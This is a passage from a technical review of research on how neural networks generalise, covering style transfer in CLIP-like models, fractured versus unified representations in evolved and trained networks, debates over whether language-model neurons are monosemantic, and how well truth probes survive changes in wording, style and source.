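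Compositional generalisation still fell well short of training directly on the tested classes in the test style. Adding a few such images to the training set never closed the gap. As the researchers added more, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the number added for every style except quickdraws.

### What the networks share between styles

A network that recognises dogs in several styles might use the same internal features for all of them or a separate set for each. Kempf and colleagues first examined the final image embeddings with a sparse autoencoder. For each tested class, they listed the most important features in two styles and measured how much the lists overlapped. Training on the other styles increased the overlap by 4.1 percentage points for sketches and 7.1 for clip art, compared with training on photographs alone.

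These increases are modest, and they come from different networks than the ones in the accuracy table. The autoencoder didn't find good features in the networks trained on captioned ImageNet photographs, so the researchers used networks trained on a larger set of web images.

Quickdraws were more useful for studying failure. A network trained on the other styles and on quickdraws from some classes correctly classified 50.7% of quickdraws from those classes, but only 1.7% from the other classes. Almost none of what it had learned about quickdraws carried over to new classes.

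The captions were one possible cause. Half of them named the style, as in "a doodle of a cat", which could have encouraged the network to keep quickdraws separate from other images. Kempf and colleagues trained another network with captions that never mentioned the style. Its final embeddings separated quickdraws from other images less clearly, but accuracy on the unseen classes was even lower, at 0.7%. Bringing the styles closer together in the final embeddings was therefore not enough to improve accuracy on those classes.

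The researchers then compared the network's earlier layers in two ways. First, they applied centred kernel alignment to the average activations for each class in each style. The resulting score is high if the same classes are close together in both styles.

The second method compared circuits. For each class in each style, the researchers estimated how much the score for that class would change if they set a neuron's activation to zero. They kept the top 10% of neurons in each layer, then linked each one to the three earlier neurons that affected it most. This gave a circuit for photographs of dogs, another for sketches of dogs, and so on.

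To compare two circuits, they divided the number of neurons found in both by the number found in either. If two circuits have 100 neurons each and share 40, the result is 40/160, or 0.25. Two random selections of 10% of the neurons would give about 0.05. The researchers also used a measure that accounts for the links between neurons. They gave each neuron a new label based on its own label and those of its neighbours, repeated this three times, and compared how often each label occurred in the two circuits. Identical circuits score 1.

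Quickdraws stood out on all of these measures. Their middle-layer representations were less similar to those of other styles, and their circuits shared fewer neurons. On the measure that includes links, quickdraws averaged a similarity of 0.218 to other styles, while the other styles averaged 0.268. Infographics, which the networks also handled poorly, were second lowest at 0.246.

Kempf and colleagues conclude that a network needs to share enough features and circuits between styles in its middle layers to generalise. If it processes doodles in a separate circuit, that circuit can learn the doodles in the training set, but it can't use the features of dogs that the network learned from photographs and paintings.

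This evidence shows that sharing accompanies generalisation, but not that sharing causes it. The researchers didn't increase or remove sharing while keeping the training data the same. Quickdraws look very different from other images, which could reduce both sharing and accuracy without one affecting the other. The comparison also covers only six styles, and a small difference in circuit similarity accompanies a very large difference in accuracy. The similarity scores therefore can't be used to predict how well a network will do on another style.

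Quickdraw circuits had low similarity even for classes the network often recognised, as the separate-circuit explanation predicts. Similarity was 0.218 for classes the network had seen as quickdraws, where it got nearly half right, and 0.211 for the others. Wrong answers alone therefore don't seem to explain the low similarity, although a network that doesn't recognise a sketched dog has no working circuit for it to share. A stronger test would turn off the neurons used for both photographs and sketches of trained classes, and check whether accuracy on new sketched classes falls more than after turning off equally important neurons used for only one style.

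The analysis also doesn't show what the shared features represent. They could encode how a dog's parts are arranged, something that depends on attention between distant patches in other models, or just the contour of an ear. Kempf and colleagues used a convolutional ResNet-50 for their main experiments and did not test whether it recognised whole shapes.

### Captions compared with labels

To find out how much the captions contributed, Kempf and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on the same mixtures, using labels.

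| Mixture | CLIP, accuracy on sketches | Classifier, accuracy on sketches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs only | 19.5% | 15.0% |
| Other styles, no sketches | 30.1% | 27.4% |
| Photographs and some sketches | 19.2% | 12.0% |
| Other styles and some sketches | 28.1% | 22.2% |
| Other styles and sketches of classes outside the test | 36.9% | 30.1% |

The classifiers also benefited from variety and seem to have learned the same shortcut, which hurt their performance more than CLIP's. Their disadvantage was smallest when training included no sketches. When training instead left out clip art or quickdraws, they did better than CLIP on the missing style, scoring 30.8% against 27.4% on clip art and 10.1% against 4.8% on quickdraws.

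Kempf and colleagues think the richer descriptions in captions may explain CLIP's overall advantage, which would make captions somewhat more important than Fang and colleagues concluded. But the two kinds of network also had different optimisers and training lengths, which could account for a few points of that advantage. In both kinds, adding other styles changed accuracy on sketches more than the choice between captions and labels did.

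### More images or more combinations?

Kempf and colleagues trained on at most about 10 million images, but much larger datasets might make up for combinations missing from training. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, tested this with simple images that varied in two labelled properties, such as colour and shape. They trained ResNet-50 networks to name both properties, then tested them on the missing combinations.

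In one experiment, each property had three values, and each value appeared in only one combination. For example, red objects might always be squares and blue objects always circles. Even with four times as many training images, accuracy was still 60–80% lower on new combinations. This is an extreme case, because nothing in the images distinguishes colour from shape. More examples of the same kind can't correct the mistake, as in the two-cue model when both cues always agree.

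Adding combinations worked much better. With 25–75% of the possible combinations in training, accuracy on the rest reached 60–80%. With more than 75% of combinations, it exceeded 90% on most datasets. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the checkpoint with the best test accuracy. Using a transformer instead of a ResNet-50 didn't improve generalisation.

*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports a similar result for networks that generate images. With the total number of training images fixed, covering more combinations improved accuracy on new combinations, while using more images of each combination did not.

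Uselis and colleagues also found that the networks' internal activity changed as the number of combinations grew. With at least a quarter of the combinations, probes could recover both properties almost perfectly, but only above three quarters did the activations become close to a sum of separate parts:

activation for a red square = part for red + part for square.

If a network represents colour and shape as separate parts that add together, the activation for a blue circle equals the activation for a blue square, plus that for a red circle, minus that for a red square. Uselis and colleagues prove that if activations follow this rule exactly and the parts are sufficiently independent, two combinations for each value are enough to train a classifier that is right about all the others. With ten colours and ten shapes, that is 20 combinations out of 100. But their own networks needed more than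 75% of the combinations to learn such features, so 20 are enough only for a network that already has them.

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) argues that this kind of structure is also necessary, and that the directions for different properties must be at right angles. Its framework describes an image by a list of properties and leaves out the relations between them. Features that meet its condition would therefore be compositional but not necessarily holistic. For example, a sum of parts for "red", "blue", "square" and "circle" doesn't indicate which shape is red.

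Large pretrained models have some of this structure. Uselis and colleagues estimated the parts from two combinations per value. The best model then identified some properties in new combinations with over 90% accuracy on every dataset, but did much worse on other properties. CLIP did best on colour, and DINOv2 on properties such as shape and orientation.

*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* reports a more favourable result. It tested CLIP on images containing objects that never appeared together in CLIP's training data, and could accurately predict performance from how often each object appeared in that data. This suggests that CLIP can reuse what it learns about common objects when they appear in new combinations. However, recognising two objects in the same picture is easier than recognising how they are arranged, because a network can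 do it by detecting each object separately.

Web datasets are unlikely to supply three quarters of all combinations. Most of the noun-adjective pairs that Uselis and colleagues examined, including plausible ones such as "melted apple", never occurred in the 400 million images of LAION-400M. A network with a different architecture may need fewer combinations. Camposampiero and Barbiero (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, trained more than 5,000 vision models and found that standard architectures have no built-in tendency to keep properties separate. Their alternative, Attribute Invariant Networks, improved accuracy by 23.43% over the baselines with 16% more parameters, whereas fully separating the properties required 600% more parameters.

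## Does gradient descent build reusable parts or tangled ones?

Standard vision architectures have no built-in tendency to keep properties such as colour and shape apart. The problem may be more general. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) proposes that training a network by gradient descent towards one fixed objective tends to leave it badly organised inside, even if its outputs are perfect.

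A fractured entangled representation (FER) is badly organised in two ways. It is fractured because the network stores one concept several times, in unconnected pieces that it uses in different contexts. It is entangled because things that should be independent affect each other. For example, the neurons that change a person's hair colour in an image generator might also change the leaves in the background. The opposite is a unified factored representation (UFR), in which the network stores each regularity once and keeps it separate from the others.

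### Two ways to draw a pair of eyes

Suppose a picture is a single row of pixels at positions x from −10 to 10, with dark eyes at −4 and 4. A unified network computes each pixel's distance from the centre, |x|, and darkens the pixel if that distance equals a stored number, 4. A fractured network stores two separate numbers, a and b, both equal to 4, and darkens the pixel if x = a or x = −b. The two networks give the same output for every pixel, but only the unified one stores the symmetry.

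The difference appears when training changes the stored numbers. In the unified network, changing c to 5 moves both eyes outwards and keeps the face symmetric, whereas changing a to 5 in the fractured network moves only the right eye. So if new training data contained only the right half of the picture, training would correct both eyes in the unified network but only the right eye in the fractured one. Changing both eyes together is an advantage only if the new face is symmetric.

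A probe wouldn't reveal the fracture. If the fractured network had one neuron for the right eye and another for the left, a probe that added their activations would still detect "eye" perfectly.

Suppose a network needs the brightness of the eyes, e, and of the mouth, m, but stores p = e + m and q = e − m. It can recover both exactly, since e = (p + q)/2 and m = (p − q)/2. But p and q are entangled, because raising p by 2 while holding q fixed raises both e and m by 1. A researcher who looked at p + q instead of p would find a feature for the eyes alone, so a better choice of directions can remove some entanglement.

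### Breeding a skull

Kumar and colleagues looked for both faults in networks small enough to inspect completely. Each network generates a single image, one pixel at a time. It takes a pixel's coordinates, x and y, and its distance from the centre, d = √(x² + y²), and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness.

Every neuron inside the network also produces one number per pixel, so its activations form a picture. Researchers can therefore see what each neuron does for every possible input, which is impossible in a language model. The neurons use several kinds of nonlinear function. A bell-shaped function of x gives the same value at x and −x, so a single neuron can make a symmetric pattern.

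Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Visitors saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT then produced the next generation by randomly changing the parent networks' weights and occasionally adding neurons or connections. Visitors had no set target and could follow whatever looked interesting, and one line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

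Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network as a series of ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then took a second network with the same layers but random weights, and trained it by gradient descent to match the skull's colour at every pixel. The two networks produced skulls that looked identical, but their neurons were very different.

In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appeared in the early layers and remained throughout. Separate neurons corresponded to the outline of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The network contained only 24 distinct neuron pictures, because many neurons carried an earlier result forward. In the trained network, the neuron pictures were irregular patchworks, many with fine patterns that looked nothing like a skull. Symmetry appeared only in the output, after 12 layers without it. Kumar and colleagues found similar differences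 for two other Picbreeder images, and when they trained networks that used only ReLU.

### Changing one weight at a time

To see what these differences do, Kumar and colleagues swept one weight at a time through a range of values, keeping the others fixed and redrawing the picture at each step. In the evolved network, one weight controlled how far the mouth opened and another made the skull appear to wink, and the picture remained a skull in both cases. In the trained network, sweeps distorted the picture and almost always broke its symmetry. The published examples are a selection, but Kumar and colleagues also released the sweeps for every weight.

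Individual neurons and weights may be the wrong things to examine, like p and q in the example, but that is unlikely to explain fully why the trained network looks more disordered than the evolved one. Kumar and colleagues also plotted the main directions of variation in the activations and changed all the weights together along random directions. The trained skull still fell apart, and the evolved one still changed in meaningful ways.

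The two networks produce the same output at every pixel even though one is fractured, which is good evidence that correct output doesn't guarantee good internal organisation. But the experiment can't test stability under distribution shift, because training covered every position in the picture and left no unfamiliar input on which the fractured network could fail. The sweeps change the weights rather than the inputs, so they are more relevant to further learning than to distribution shift.

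The sweeps also favour the evolved network. NEAT makes new pictures by changing weights, and visitors chose the pictures they liked. A network whose picture collapsed after a small change would have had few attractive offspring. Selection over many generations therefore rewarded the property that the sweeps measure, while gradient descent did not. The evolved network also already produced the target picture with a few regular functions, so a compact solution was certain to exist.

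Kumar and colleagues think the order of learning is an important cause of fracture. The skull's ancestors were symmetric long before they looked like a skull, so its later features could build on that symmetry. The gradient descent network was trained on the finished picture from the start. In an earlier experiment, Woolley and Stanley used NEAT to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets, without people choosing the parents. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals. This suggests that a fixed target matters more than gradient descent, although network size is only an indirect sign of fracture.

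The same argument might apply to language models, which learn arithmetic and calculus at the same time. If a model needs arithmetic for calculus before it has learned arithmetic properly, it might develop a separate, cruder version. Kumar and colleagues offer this as a conjecture and doubt that anyone could work out the best order for all training data by hand.

### Pruning and depth

*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether gradient descent could find better-organised solutions in the right kind of network. When the researchers kept the evolved network's wiring and retrained its other weights from random values, many neuron pictures became roughly symmetric. The result depended heavily on the training settings and never matched the original network, but it suggests that the wiring accounts for part of the difference.

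To compare networks, Do and colleagues turned the weight sweep into a score. They changed each non-zero weight by a small amount, repainted the picture and asked a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, whether it still showed the object. The score is

compositional score = number of weights that pass / number of non-zero weights.

Similarity-based pruning is meant to remove redundancy. In each layer, the method compares the neurons' pictures to find each neuron's closest match. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the method deletes one of the two neurons at random by setting all its incoming and outgoing weights to zero. The remaining network trains further, and the process repeats. One network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343, and the pictures of its remaining neurons were clearer and more symmetric.

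Do and colleagues compared their method with three standard pruning methods that left the same number of weights. They also tried it with different optimisers, the procedures that compute each training step.

| Pruning method | Skull | Butterfly | Apple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each of three standard methods | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Similarity-based, lowest-scoring optimiser | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Similarity-based, middle optimiser | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
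| Similarity-based, highest-scoring optimiser | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Even in the best pruned network, 72% of the weights failed the test. The comparison by Do and colleagues also includes scores of 0.63, 0.86 and 0.57, probably for the original Picbreeder networks, so pruning seems to close only part of the gap.

The score has two weaknesses besides its reliance on a vision-language model, which Do and colleagues acknowledge is an imperfect judge. A weight that does nothing passes the test, because changing it leaves the picture intact. A network that can't produce a recognisable skull scores zero, however well organised it is. Interpreting the score therefore requires looking at the unaltered pictures and the pictures of individual neurons as well.

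Depth also mattered. When Do and colleagues added or removed up to three layers, the score peaked at a particular depth for each picture and fell quickly on either side. The best depth tended to be greater for pictures that were harder to compress, but compressibility predicted it only to within about six layers. Being off by three layers was enough to lose most of the benefit, so finding the right depth still takes trial and error. Small transformers also learned the structural grammar rule most often at an intermediate depth.

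The paper's theoretical explanation is less convincing. The paper considers all the weight settings that solve a task and estimates what share of them use separate, reusable parts. This share should be largest in a network just wide and deep enough for the task. For a task with three parts, the best size is two layers of six neurons, where the paper calculates that the share is at most (6 × 5 × 4)/6⁶, or about 0.3%. Yet its main explanation for why gradient descent succeeds at this size assumes that the share is close to 100%. In a small simulation with ten runs for each size, solutions with reusable parts were most common at a width of six, so the prediction may be right for some other reason.

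### Training a network to be regular

Sheppard and colleagues try to improve a network's organisation during training, rather than cleaning it up afterwards by pruning. They do this with a second network, which they call a unified factored organizer (UFO).

The UFO is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. In one version, the input is a single neuron's activations over a batch of examples, and the autoencoder has to squeeze them into two numbers. A simple symmetric pattern is easy to reconstruct from so little information, while an irregular patchwork is not. The main network learns to minimise

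total loss = task loss + λ × reconstruction error,

where λ sets how much regularity matters. It starts at zero and rises gradually, so that the penalty doesn't stop the network from learning the task.

Two details of the training make the penalty harder to avoid. The training program rescales every neuron's activations to the same average and spread, so the network can't reduce the error by making them smaller. The autoencoder also learns only from the activations it already reconstructs best, because otherwise it could learn to reproduce irregular patterns, and the main network would have no reason to change them.

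Sheppard and colleagues trained networks with and without a UFO to paint the Picbreeder butterfly. The painted butterflies were nearly identical, but the neurons trained with a UFO followed the butterfly's symmetry much more closely. This comparison relies on looking at pictures of the neurons, so they also tested whether a UFO helps a transformer generalise on division modulo 97, the task where grokking can take tens of thousands of steps.

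With both a UFO and weight decay, the transformer reached 99% accuracy on the test problems in about 12 times fewer steps than with weight decay alone, taking the median over eight seeds for the fastest version of the method. Without weight decay, a UFO could reduce the number of steps more than 100-fold, but that baseline had no regulariser. Both figures count only the transformer's steps and exclude the autoencoder's training.

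These gains show that a penalty on irregular activations can help a network find a general solution sooner, but not that it removes fracture. In the example with the eyes, the separate neurons for the left and right eyes both have very simple pictures, so a UFO might leave them as they are. A more direct test would be to change part of one wing of the trained butterfly and check whether the matching part of the other wing changes too.

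The version that compresses one neuron's activations over many examples is also impractical for large datasets, because its input grows with the number of examples. The alternative from Sheppard and colleagues compresses a whole layer's activations for one example at a time, which should make it usable in larger models.

### From one picture to a language model

Large models learn from many examples of the same regularity, which might lead them to store it only once. Kumar and colleagues suggest training a network to paint two skulls, then four, then eight, to see whether it eventually learns that skulls are symmetric. In a related experiment, Do and colleagues trained one network to paint three different pictures, and the separate features that pruning had produced in single-picture networks disappeared. But three unrelated objects have much less in common than three skulls, so this result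 is little evidence of what happens when the examples share a regularity.

For language models, Kumar and colleagues rely mostly on inconsistent behaviour as evidence. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but totalled 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 every time. GPT-4o could replace chosen numbers in a list but not chosen words in a sentence. It could also draw a man's hand with an extra thumb, but not an ape's. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the models use different mechanisms for what should be the same operation.

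A single mechanism could also produce these failures. A model might have one procedure for adding but extract the numbers less reliably from sentences about animals. The examples are also few and come from models that are now old, and GPT-4 already answered the question about animals correctly. Kumar and colleagues reply that GPT-4 may have learned more separate cases, just as the network trained to draw the skull produces a perfect image despite its tangled internals. This is possible, but if failures support the hypothesis and successes don't count against it, behaviour can't settle the question.

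Better evidence comes from inside networks. A transformer trained on moves from the board game Othello learned to keep track of the board, but later researchers found that it did so with many narrow rules. One rule updated squares B4, C4 and D4 if someone had just played A4 and both B4 and C4 were occupied. A person would use one rule for every position on the board. Other researchers found that language models do arithmetic partly with rules for particular ranges of numbers.

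Other evidence suggests that gradient descent builds reusable parts. Pythia-1B's agreement circuit worked in several sentence structures, and BLOOM-1B replaced some single-language features with ones shared across languages. Large models therefore seem to contain both shared and duplicated mechanisms, and nobody has measured how common each is across a whole model.

### Would clean neurons refute the hypothesis?

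Research from late 2026 challenges the idea that large networks are tangled. The strongest claim comes from *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata examined the language model Qwen3-32B and counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. By this count, roughly 90% had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs and 2–4% remained unexplained.

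Cammarata argues that researchers mistook a different process for superposition. As a neuron develops during training, it starts responding to new inputs related to the ones it already responds to. One neuron first responded to "iy", then to "diy" and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron responded to two unrelated inputs.

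The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis. The figure depends on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as one job. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* makes a similar point about the field. Researchers may say that a neuron has a single meaning because it responds to similar inputs, because a short description fits it, or because it has one effect on the output, and a neuron can pass one of these tests but fail another.

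*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that helps produce the word "John" in seemingly unrelated texts, some about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and others about the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap, who did this research in a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

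Other measurements also suggest that neurons are useful units to study. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons give as sparse a description of a language model as sparse autoencoder features do. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, found that most neurons in the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had either one role or one that mattered far more than the rest, although some had several important ones. Written descriptions of the neurons could be used to distinguish passages a neuron responded to from random text with 95% accuracy.

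If these findings hold up, they are evidence against entanglement, at least within single neurons, but they don't rule it out in the weights. A neuron with one function can still send its output to many others, so changing one of its weights might affect several unrelated abilities. Kumar and colleagues measured entanglement by changing weights, while the new studies mostly examine what activates a neuron and what it adds to the output.

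Clean neurons are much weaker evidence about fracture. The Othello rule for A4 is clean because it applies in one easily described situation and does one thing, but the network is still fractured because it uses many such rules where one would do. Similarly, a language model could have one clean set of neurons for counting pencils and another for counting geese. An audit that described each neuron correctly would give this model a perfect score despite the duplication.

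To detect fracture, researchers have to compare the neurons that a model uses for the same concept in different contexts. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact. This doesn't by itself show fracture, because the neurons may all work together whenever the fact comes up. The model's knowledge would be fractured if it used one group of neurons to answer "Who wrote the fourth Gospel?" and an unconnected group to complete "The fourth Gospel was written by". Researchers could help distinguish these cases by switching off the neurons that matter for one wording and testing the model on the other.

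The number of neurons involved makes it difficult to work out which ones do the same job in different places, even if each has a clear description. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the part of the model they studied, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), applied the same limit on the loss to 23 open models. Within each of four model families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

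There is some evidence that models reuse neurons for new purposes. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. A unified representation should make this reuse possible, but the reuse doesn't show that the model had stored each function only once.

### Do less fractured features hold up better under shift?

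Nobody seems to have shown yet that reusable parts hold up better than tangled ones under distribution shift. Kumar and colleagues expect fracture to do most harm where training data are sparse, because a rule learned in one context may not apply in another, but they don't test this on unfamiliar inputs. Do and colleagues start from the observation that current models are brittle under distribution shift, but their score measures changes to weights. Sheppard and colleagues test generalisation, but only in-distribution.

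The closest evidence is the low circuit overlap in the CLIP-style networks that failed on doodles. This looks like fracture, but it may not have caused the failure. To help test whether it did, researchers could train two networks on the same images, one with a UFO and one without, check that the UFO increased sharing between styles, and compare the networks on the missing combinations of class and style.

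The answer may depend on the kind of shift. A shared feature should help with new combinations, because what the network learns about it in one context applies in the others. Duplicates could help under noise or blur. If noise disrupts the unified network's calculation of |x|, both eyes disappear, while the fractured network might lose only one. Aubret and colleagues gave a similar explanation for their networks' robustness to noise.

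## Do a language model's internal directions for truth keep working on new kinds of text?

If a language model represented truth as a single feature, that feature should distinguish true statements from false ones on any topic and in any wording. "Paris is in France" and "Eleven is not smaller than four" have little in common except that both are true, so truth is a demanding test of whether a feature stays stable under distribution shift.

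To train a truth probe, researchers give a model statements labelled true or false and record its activations at one layer. They usually use the last token, because by then the model has processed the whole statement. The simplest probe's direction is the difference φ = μ₊ − μ₋ between the average activations for true statements, μ₊, and false ones, μ₋. A new statement with activations h gets the score φ·h. The labels record whether each statement is actually true, so a probe can misclassify a statement because the model hasn't learned the fact.

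The usual measure of success is AUROC, the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. Suppose two true statements score 0.9 and 0.6, and two false ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a completely reversed ranking gives 0. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if every score rises by the same amount on new text. But a threshold chosen on the old text may then label every statement true.

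### The case for a single direction

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, argued that large enough models represent the truth of simple factual statements along a direction in their activations. They tested LLaMA-2 models on short statements about cities, translations and numbers. Probes trained on one set of statements worked on others, and changing activations along this direction made a model treat false statements as true.

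They also checked whether the probes were just detecting likely text. For statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", truth correlated at 0.85 with the probability the largest model gave the statement. For negated statements the correlation was −0.63, because the model still gives "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe that only detected likely text would therefore fail on negated statements.

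Training a model to predict the next word may reward it for tracking truth. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that false statements tend to occur near other false statements, so a model that recognises one can better predict the text that follows. In a set of labelled news articles, two events from the same article were both certainly false about twice as often as they would be if falsehoods occurred independently.

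In one experiment, a small transformer was trained on pairs of facts that were either both correct or both random. It memorised the facts first and later separated true from false by comparing the answer it predicted with the one in the text. "True" here only means "most frequent in training", and the comparison depends on the model retrieving the fact.

### Negation and the two-pixel problem

Let x₁ be +1 if a city is in the country a statement names and −1 if it isn't, and let x₂ be −1 if the statement contains "not" and +1 if it doesn't. The statement is true when x₁x₂ = +1, so truth is a holistic feature here, like whether two pixels match.

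A probe trained only on plain statements can succeed by reading a simpler feature that agrees with truth on those statements, and it will then rank false negated statements above true ones. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. Probes trained on plain statements were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4, but their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both.

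Probes trained on easier statements did poorly on harder ones, even in later layers. A probe trained on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five cities, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on five-city lists. With two cities, the model can check each one without counting. The five-city statements are also longer, so counting may not be the only cause.

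### Frozen and retrained probes

The 0.57 came from a probe whose direction stayed fixed when the statements changed, and the 0.82 came from a new probe trained on the new statements. Comparing the two kinds of probe helps locate a failure.

| Frozen probe | Retrained probe | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Works | Works | The direction is stable |
| Fails | Works | The information remains but its direction has changed |
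| Fails | Fails | The layer no longer encodes truth in a form the probe can read |

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a paper on why truth probes fail, cites research that describes context as rotating and rescaling the truth direction without destroying it. If a new context rotated the direction by 90 degrees, a probe trained on the old context could drop to chance accuracy, while one retrained on the new context could still be perfectly accurate.

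### The brittleness study

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) retrained their probes on the altered text, so a drop in the probes' performance can't be explained by the truth direction simply moving.

The researchers tested ten models from four families (OLMo, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3) on four datasets. One dataset contains simple true and false statements, and the other three contain questions joined to right or wrong answers. The researchers read truth from the models in three ways: they trained a linear probe on the activations, trained a small neural network on the activations, and asked the model whether each statement was correct, comparing the probabilities of the two possible answers.

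To make the text unfamiliar, they added typing errors or stray punctuation, negated statements, translated them into French and Spanish, or changed the word order to resemble the speech of Yoda in *Star Wars*, as in "Much to learn, you still have." They measured unfamiliarity by perplexity. If a model gives the N tokens of a statement probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) × the sum of ln pᵢ).

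A model that gives every token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. For OLMo, whose training data are public, statements with higher perplexity contained sequences that were rarer in that data.

On the simple statements, all three methods started with an AUROC of at least 0.96 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but their AUROC fell as perplexity rose. The paper fits a line to each decline, and the table gives the slopes for the neural-network probe. A more negative slope means a faster decline.

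| Model | Simple statements | MMLU, an exam benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-4B | −0.07 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.43 | −1.76 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.53 | −5.30 |
| OLMo-7B, before instruction training | −1.45 | −0.40 |

Haller and colleagues conclude that models judge truth by superficial resemblance to their training text. A model's representation of truth degraded as text became less like its training text. It degraded just as steeply on exam questions that the model answered correctly, so a right answer on a benchmark doesn't imply a robust representation.

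The slopes are hard to interpret, however, because they aren't falls in AUROC, and a slope standardised in the usual way could not go below −1. Larger models usually assign lower perplexity to the same text, so an equal fall in AUROC could occur over a narrower range of perplexity and produce a steeper slope. This may explain part of the poor result for the 70-billion-weight Llama.

Gemma's apparent robustness is also doubtful. In most cases, its linear probes had slopes of exactly 0.00 with no measurable error, which would happen if the probes had learned nothing and stayed at chance throughout. The researchers excluded the smallest Llama model for a similar reason, since its AUROC of 0.59 on the original statements left little room to fall.

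### What fails when the wording changes?

Retraining rules out one explanation for the decline, but others remain. A typing error can make a true statement false without changing its label. For example, "Bamako is the capital of Mali" could become "Bamako is the capital of Bali" and still be labelled "true". Other errors may leave the meaning clear to a person but stop the model from recognising a name. Under Ravfogel and colleagues' account, the model would then have no expected answer to compare with the one in the text, so its feature for truth could be intact but lack the input it needs.

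The choice of layer could matter too. Haller and colleagues chose the layer that worked best on the original statements and kept it for the altered ones. Poulis and colleagues found that truth becomes readable in later layers for statements that require more processing, so garbled text might also need a later layer.

The probes can't be the whole problem, because the model's direct answers also became less reliable. But the model could be misreading the altered sentences or misjudging whether they are true. One possible control is to prompt the model to restore each altered sentence and keep only those it restores correctly. If true and false statements were still harder to separate in this subset, there would be much stronger evidence that the truth representation itself is at fault.

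Unfamiliarity, at least as measured by perplexity, doesn't fully explain the drop in AUROC either. Translation hardly changed perplexity but lowered AUROC more than its perplexity would predict, and topics with low perplexity weren't consistently more robust. Negation didn't make retrained probes perform worse, although frozen probes often fail on it, so in that case the information was still there and only the old direction stopped working.

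### Separating style, topic and source

A deployed probe is more likely to encounter a new writing style, topic or source of questions than typing errors or Yoda's word order. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, changed these three things one at a time. They took 500 medical exam questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, and used a language model to write each one as textbook prose, a patient's question, a clinical note and casual internet text. Frozen probes trained on the textbook versions had an average AUROC of 0.775 across four models with 2 to 8 billion weights.

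| Change | Average fall in AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| New medical specialties | 0.031 |
| New writing styles | 0.095 |
| Questions from MMLU's medical subjects | 0.12 |
| Questions from MedMCQA, an Indian exam collection | 0.21 |

Mishra and colleagues describe the truth direction as largely robust to style, which is somewhat generous because a probe with an AUROC of 0.775 is only 0.275 above chance. A fall of 0.095 removes about a third of that margin, and a fall of 0.21 removes about three quarters. The fall for style also ranged from 0.080 to 0.160 depending on how they chose the layer, so style isn't clearly less harmful than the switch to MMLU. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites a result in which a change of style alone reduced probes on a 27-billion-weight model to chance.

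Clinical notes were the hardest style for every model. Training the probe on a mixture of all four styles recovered an average of 0.061 on the three new styles. Much of the loss therefore came from the probe's original training data, and the activations still contained information that a better-chosen direction could capture.

The failure on MedMCQA was more puzzling. When the researchers rewrote 100 of its questions in the format of the original exam, AUROC barely changed, from 0.561 to 0.559. They suspect the cause is how exam writers constructed the wrong answers, but they inferred this by ruling out other causes and did not test it directly. If they are right, the probes had partly learned to tell correct answers from one particular kind of mistake.

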